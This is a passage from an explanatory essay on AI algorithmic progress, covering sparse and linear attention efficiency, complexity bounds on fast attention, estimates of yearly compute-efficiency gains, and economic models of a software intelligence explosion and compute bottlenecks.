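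| Context length | Reduction in attention arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.9 times |
| 131,072 | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4 times |
| No limit | 32 times |

Both formulas are O(n^2), so comparing growth rates alone would show no improvement. The practical gain comes from making the n^2 term 32 times smaller.

How much this helps the whole model depends on how much of the model's arithmetic is attention. In a layer of width 8,192, the reduction would make the total arithmetic 4% to 7% smaller at 8,192 tokens, but 8 to 12 times smaller at a million tokens. The lower figure in each range is for programs that already skip computing attention to later tokens.

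Running times improve less than operation counts. At a million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text, compared with the 28.4-fold reduction in arithmetic. They explain that the program also has to select the blocks, gather the matching data and divide the work evenly, and that it reads memory in a less regular pattern.

### Whether fast attention is possible for every input

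Linear and sparse attention both give approximate answers. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Alman and Song (2023) found that whether a method can be fast and accurate for every input depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys can be. For vectors with on the order of log n entries, each between −B and B, attention can be approximated very accurately in time that grows only slightly faster than n if B grows more slowly than √(log n).

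If B grows as fast as √(log n), they proved that no algorithm can guarantee very high accuracy in truly subquadratic time, meaning time that grows like n^1.99 or any other fixed power below 2. The proof shows how to use attention to find the two most similar strings across a pair of lists. Similar strings get high scores, and the exponential magnifies the differences between scores, so accurate attention outputs would reveal the most similar pair.

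This proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems with sufficiently long clauses much faster than by trying every combination of true and false values. If the hypothesis is true, finding the closest pair takes about n^2 steps.

*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) extended the result to very rough approximations. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers ½ is never wrong by more than ½. The paper proved that, under the same hypothesis, no truly subquadratic method can guarantee a smaller error on every input. It also proved that no method can quickly find the few keys that receive most of the attention, even after preparing the data in advance. This seemed to explain why the indexers in sparse attention still score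 every token.

But the strong hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI disproved in October 2026, so the strong hypothesis is also false. These lower bounds no longer rule out accurate subquadratic attention. The disproof doesn't provide a fast attention algorithm, because the proofs of the bounds only show how to turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast satisfiability algorithm, not the reverse. Whether accurate subquadratic attention is possible for every input is an open question again.

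Alman and Song's fast algorithm doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but it limits the size of the entries, and *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, found that real models rarely meet this condition. Developers only need a method that works on the text, code and images their models process, and the main evidence that a method does so comes from trained models.

### What developers chose in 2025 and 2026

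DeepSeek's first test was unusually clean because sparse attention was the only change to the architecture of an existing model. After further training on about 944 billion tokens, the new version performed about as well as the old one on standard benchmarks and in users' ratings. It scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long texts. Other models have since adopted the method, including Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0*, which uses it for contexts of 256,000 tokens that include images and video, according to its technical report (2026).

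*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by merging the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens before attention. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, report that this compresses them by a factor of between 4 and 128. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

MiniMax built an early model from a mixture of linear and full attention to save computing power, then returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The mixed design had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team found ways to measure and fix this weakness, but could not tell whether others would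 appear in still larger models, and testing for them would have taken a great deal of computing power.

Sun also describes practical problems with linear attention. In theory, it takes less computation than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but existing programs for it spent much of their time waiting for memory. It was also more sensitive to rounding errors and didn't yet work well with standard ways of speeding up a service, such as reusing earlier parts of a conversation. MiniMax had also tried limiting attention to recent tokens, but quality fell noticeably as the context grew.

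By June 2026, MiniMax had moved to sparse attention for its M3 model. Lai and colleagues tested the method on a model with 109 billion parameters, either training it with sparse attention almost from the start or converting it late in training.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Converted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
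| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Retrieval from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After extra training on long texts, the converted model also scored within a point of full attention on two sets of tests with 128,000 tokens. These results are encouraging, but MiniMax's earlier mixed design had also matched full attention on benchmarks before its weaknesses became clear. The main quality tests also use far fewer than the million tokens at which the speedups are largest.

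Linear attention is also still in use. Lai and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen among the models that mix it with full attention, and *FlashQLA* (November 2026) presented a more efficient way to spread one linear attention method across several chips. The leading closed labs publish little about their architectures, so it is unclear how much they rely on either approach.

Reducing the number of comparisons has helped mainly because contexts became much longer. At 512 tokens, attention was a small part of the arithmetic, and FlashAttention was faster than the approximate methods. At a million tokens, attention is nearly all of it, and developers can retrain a model to work with an approximation and write programs that suit the chip.

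### Cheaper models and more capable ones

DeepSeek's first sparse model produced answers more cheaply than its predecessor but was not more capable, since the answers were of about the same quality. Sun remarks that developers with unlimited computing power would have little reason to use linear or sparse attention.

A speedup can still lead to new capabilities if it makes longer inputs practical. Before FlashAttention, no transformer had done better than chance on Path-X, a test of whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in an image. The model reads the image as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens. Dao and colleagues' model reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and they attribute this entirely to the longer sequence.

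Developers can also use the savings to let a model reason for longer. Given a larger reasoning budget, the smaller V4 model performs comparably to the larger one on reasoning tasks, though it still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. But V4's overall improvement over V3.2 is weak evidence of how much the more efficient attention helped, since DeepSeek also changed the model's size and training method.

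A speedup usually increases effective compute much less than it reduces the work of processing long texts. For a developer training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, eliminating the computation in attention would reduce the arithmetic by 14%, equivalent to having about 17% more compute. The same improvement could cut the arithmetic for processing a million tokens by a factor of 21. Most training still uses shorter sequences. Lai and colleagues, for example, added about 140 billion tokens of long-context training to a run of 3 trillion.

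Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, may increase the speedup's benefit for training because the model often generates long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training, which includes this stage, as for its pre-training. If the figure were exactly 10%, eliminating all of the post-training compute would have saved only about 9% of the total. The possible saving will grow if developers use a larger share of their compute to train models for long tasks.

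## Comparing with what has made AI training more efficient

Eliminating attention's arithmetic would save only about 14% of a training run on 8,192-token texts, yet the compute developers need to reach the same capability falls several-fold every year. If better growth rates explained much of that fall, new theorems about growth rates would deserve more weight in forecasts. Developers found most of the improvements by experiment, without using complexity theory. But the largest one, the switch to transformers, seems to have brought something like a better growth rate.

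### Measuring the yearly fall in compute

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers first work out how capability rises with training compute for a fixed set of methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which shifts this curve to the left on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis. The rate of progress is the size of this shift over a year.

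This requires a single scale for models from different years, but most benchmarks are useful only until models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program then finds the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

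The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share their methods and data but differ in compute. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

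e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year in total. Better methods therefore account for a little over half of the rise, and extra compute for the rest.

The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold fall per year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. In the formula, a small k means that compute accounts for little of the improvement and better methods account for the rest.

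Other estimates vary just as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study that Ho co-wrote, found that the required compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

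| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | up to 2025 | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the highest b | up to 2025 | about 9 times (range 3 to 40) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The choice of models explains some of the spread. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Many people believe the developers of these two models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models could match them with far less compute, which would make progress look faster than it was for developers who already had good methods.

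In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number of operations in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

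Kaplan has seen far better data than outsiders have, so the statement is strong evidence that methods matter more than the size of the final run. It is harder to turn into a yearly rate, because we know only that a model took less than 10^26 operations, not how many it took. The size of the final run also leaves out the compute used for experiments and synthetic data, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

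### Testing improvements one at a time

At the rate in the 2024 study, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the changes responsible. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

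| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute saved by the modern choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function in the feed-forward step | GeLU | 1.17 times |
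| Cosine schedule for the size of the updates | Other common schedules | less than 1.05 times |

You can't simply multiply these savings together. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern design than in its original one because the other parts no longer suit it.

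Together, the tested changes, including the switch to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brings the total to about 76, still 290 times less than 22,000.

### Two loss curves

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some improvements save more at larger scales. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a memory of fixed size. They trained both types at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. For each amount of compute, C, they took the lowest loss that any size had reached and fitted a curve. With older components in the transformer, the two curves are:

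transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9·C^(−0.089)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks faster for the transformer, but starts from a larger constant. These are the same ingredients as in the comparison between Strassen's method and the schoolbook one, so the crossover formula applies:

C* = (74.9/39.7)^(1/(0.089 − 0.067)) ≈ 3 × 10^12

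The last column of the table shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's loss.

| Transformer's training compute | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss with the same compute | Extra compute for the LSTM to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 1.4 times |
| 10^16 | 4.72 | 5.26 | 14 times |
| 10^19 | 3.43 | 4.02 | 130 times |
| 10^22 | 2.73 | 3.23 | 1,300 times |

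The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, whose saving grows nearly tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. In contrast, the curves for older and newer transformers have almost the same exponent, as do those for SGD and AdamW.

A gap of 0.022 between exponents is tiny. The 12-by-12 scheme for matrix multiplication had a gap of about 0.01 over Strassen's method, which put its crossover size above 10^155 rows. Transformers still helped because their starting penalty was only 1.9 and developers in 2017 were already using millions of times more compute than the crossover. With the 12-by-12 scheme's penalty of 36, their crossover would be at about 10^71 operations, making the better exponent useless.

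A better scaling exponent is only an empirical counterpart of an asymptotic speedup, though. These exponents come from fitting curves to small models and could change at larger scales, whereas a theorem holds for every size above some threshold. Even the crossover at 3 × 10^12 is below the range of the data, since the fits start at 10^16.

The exponents also measure how well a network learns from its training, not how many steps it takes to process a text. Anyone who compared only step counts would have kept the LSTM, because its work grows in proportion to n for a text of n tokens, while the transformer's attention step takes on the order of n^2 operations.

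### How much the 88% depends on extrapolation

The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With 100 times as much compute, its rule makes the model about 29 times as large and uses about 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the model and the text should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but about 18 at 10^24.

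They used these results to reconstruct the total gain for a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train. The gains multiply, so the shares in the last column are based on their logarithms.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
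| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total. But nobody trained an LSTM with close to 10^22 operations. The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Gundlach and colleagues also tested gaps between the exponents that were 25% larger or smaller than the one they measured. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of it in every case.

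The LSTM's curve is probably the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs. More careful tuning might have given the LSTM a better exponent. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which means the compute needed fell by about 2.1 times a year instead of 2.8. Better data might explain the difference, but so might errors in the exponents. Replying to readers online, Fogelson stressed that the paper doesn't claim data must explain the difference, and that it measures loss instead of performance on tasks.

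### Progress without new ideas

If an improvement is scale-dependent, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method you compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows 4.1 times a year, the trend for notable models. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The advantage over LSTMs would keep growing even if nobody invented anything new, as long as developers kept increasing training compute.

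Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct for this. Suppose the company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3 times. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods with its 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, it might find that the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects this bias to be small when companies compare methods a few months apart, but it is much larger in a comparison that reaches back to 2012.

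Because the gains depend on scale, developers with little compute have also benefited less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have improved training efficiency by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware.

Josephson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in work that Epoch AI published in May 2025. They divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at small scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the scale is large. In tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three compute-independent improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. For the transformer, they cite gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and attribute perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain since 2017 to compute-dependent advances.

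Their evidence for the division is more limited than Gundlach and colleagues' curves, because they ran experiments at only one size and relied on published work for the rest. The two studies also disagree about small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers were well ahead of LSTMs even in the smallest runs, so researchers could have noticed the advantage without a large budget, though they would have needed to test several sizes to see that it was growing.

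### Better data, reinforcement learning and Muon

Many other gains have no counterpart in complexity theory. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer methods by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

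Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. One recent dataset relied on a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from messier text. They also point out that many newer methods helped mainly by keeping very large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in tests with small models.

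Reinforcement learning has raised capability even when the loss from pre-training, the first stage of training, stayed the same. Kaplan's article gives figures for both companies' models on Anthropic's version of the capability index that grew out of Ho and colleagues' work. Each company measures loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
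|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite its worse loss, because o3 had learned to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. Their total doesn't include this gain, and part of the extra compute it requires is used after training, because a reasoning model uses more for each answer.

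Muon, an optimizer from 2024, is a purely mathematical idea that came from practice. An optimizer turns the gradients from each batch of text into changes to the model's parameters. For each weight matrix, Muon averages the recent gradients and then makes all the singular values of the result roughly equal. An update with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 ends up with all three close to 1, so the model also learns from patterns that a few dominant ones would otherwise outweigh. Muon does this approximately, using a handful of matrix multiplications.

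In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW. Researchers at Stanford then tuned the competing optimizers more carefully and found smaller gains for methods of this type, about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon's advantage would shrink with scale, unlike the transformer's, which grows. Developers could measure the benefit directly in training runs, without working out what a proven growth rate means for real models.

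### Why the yearly figures remain uncertain

Compute and methods improved together, so it is hard for a statistical model to separate their effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the 2024 study's total about ten times smaller. That would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 2,200, slightly below Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction. Ho and colleagues' later method avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models, but it uses only three families of four models each. It also assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this assumption.

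Better training text also accounts for part of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance, so calling the whole fall algorithmic progress can be misleading. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, makes the small model look efficient because its training compute excludes the compute used to train the stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Synthetic data can hide compute in the same way, and outsiders often don't know how much synthetic data a developer used.

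Capability also has no natural unit. Doubling every score on Ho and colleagues' scale would not change the sixfold estimate, because b and k would both double. But stretching only the top of the scale would change the estimate, and the shape of the scale depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. A single score also can't represent differences between skills. For example, Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

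Loss is more clearly defined than capability, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The two measures can also give different results about whether progress is speeding up. Since the start of 2026, OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025, according to an analysis by the evaluator METR that Radar Digital describes, while measures of capability have not accelerated as much.

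## How takeoff forecasts use algorithmic progress

Takeoff forecasters start from the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and ask how much faster that fall would be if AI systems did the research. Better algorithms would make these AI researchers more numerous or more capable, and they would then find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this loop could plausibly keep accelerating progress even without new hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

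### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a standard equation from the economics of research. If S is software efficiency, L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, then

rate of change of S = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

Here a is a constant and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as software gets better.

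Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. If C stays fixed, dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Every time S doubles, the next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λα is larger than β, which means that

r = λα/β > 1

Economists define the returns to research, r, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research labour to date doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

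Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2. In the table, λα stays at 0.3 while r varies.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter |

In the median case, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. If each later doubling were 3.4% shorter than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 11 months. Since that is impossible, the model includes a limit on how good software can get, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress then slows.

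### Estimating the returns to research

Davidson and Houlden began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
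| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before automation arrives | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are rough judgements, and several are large enough to move r across the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two other methods. Using the number of published papers as the measure of research input, they got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though with very large uncertainties. They also used figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7 times and its staff about 2.3 times, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. The natural logarithms of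 these figures are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, so the returns when both inputs grow are

1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and it has a weight of one-third, so r falls to about 0.32. For the same reason, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1.

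Epoch AI's essay on software progress suggests that efficiency now rises about tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the OpenAI calculation roughly doubles r to 0.67, which is still too low for acceleration. The essay also argues that these takeoff models overestimate the effect of research effort, because some of the measured gains came from training larger AI models with existing methods.

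Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers correct for fixed compute. Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 3 at this step. If they divided r by three instead, it would fall below 1 at the next step.

### A cap on the speed of research

In the equation above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many economists instead use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which can include a hard bottleneck. If Y is the speed of research and w is the weight of compute, then

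Y = [w·C^ρ + (1−w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the product of powers used above. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise output.

Suppose C, L and Y all equal 1 today and C stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so Y approaches w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research could not become more than 32 times faster than today, however many AI researchers there were.

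The table also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which many studies report instead of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1 million times the labour | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

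Halving ρ squares the cap, so a small error in measuring substitution changes the cap greatly. The effect is much smaller early on. With 1,000 times the labour, moving from ρ = −0.2 to ρ = −0.1 raises the speed only from 10 to 18.

The cap also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the cap at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI researchers' argument for a strong bottleneck. They cited a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that such a value would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, could not reproduce that exact limit but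 calculated a cap on speed of about sixfold. Progress would continue at that speed for a while, then slow down as improvements became harder to find.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

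log(compute per worker) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With σ = 0.7, the company buys 1.6 times as much compute per worker, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. With σ = 2.58, it buys six times as much and spends three times as much on compute per worker.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those have become more expensive as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, they estimated a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

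The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its relative price fell, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But they also kept paying for near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with staff.

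If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input, and progress can accelerate only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

*Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* is the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's work. In it, they say they would choose the second estimate if they had to, and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck. But the data for that estimate are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant.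 The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Readers of the forum version pointed out that more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If both labour and the number of experiments double whenever software efficiency doubles, total research input doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The cap then rises as software improves, and an explosion is possible even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

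Whitfill and Wu accepted the point. When they re-estimated the version with compute, assuming algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. With equal weights, 0.89 corresponds to an initial cap of about 270. A σ one standard error lower gives a cap of 14, and one standard error higher gives practically no cap. The result is so sensitive to σ that data from four companies can't settle the question.

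The readers' argument doesn't automatically apply to near-frontier experiments. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, its near-frontier experiments need as much compute as before. It could instead stop advancing the frontier for a while and use less compute for each experiment on models of the same capability. Whether that would work depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models, which Josephson calls a key crux. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

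Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago. If these experiments were the main bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck, though developers also hired many more researchers over the same period.

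Davidson has other reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing. Factory studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in labour per unit of capital, while an explosion would involve factors of thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey for one forecast, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That gain alone would reach the cap at ρ = −0.4.

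A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the simple CES model also conflicts with the historical record. Over 13 years, the commenter said, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and research labour by only three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, the shortage of labour should have made more compute nearly worthless, yet companies kept buying it. Davidson found this argument compelling against the version of the model that uses compute as an input, but weaker against the version that uses near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

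The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If that company would make progress ten times more slowly, it would be odd for the benefit of better researchers to stop at exactly today's level. Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. A defender of that version could answer that the slow company has more compute than its staff can use, while real researchers keep asking for more.

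Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's essay puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, so the two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

Most of this debate leaves out AI's need for data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects this need to slow an intelligence explosion, because AI must first learn research skills. Davidson thinks companies will be able to overcome the problem by spending money.

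### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold. They draw the main quantities at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
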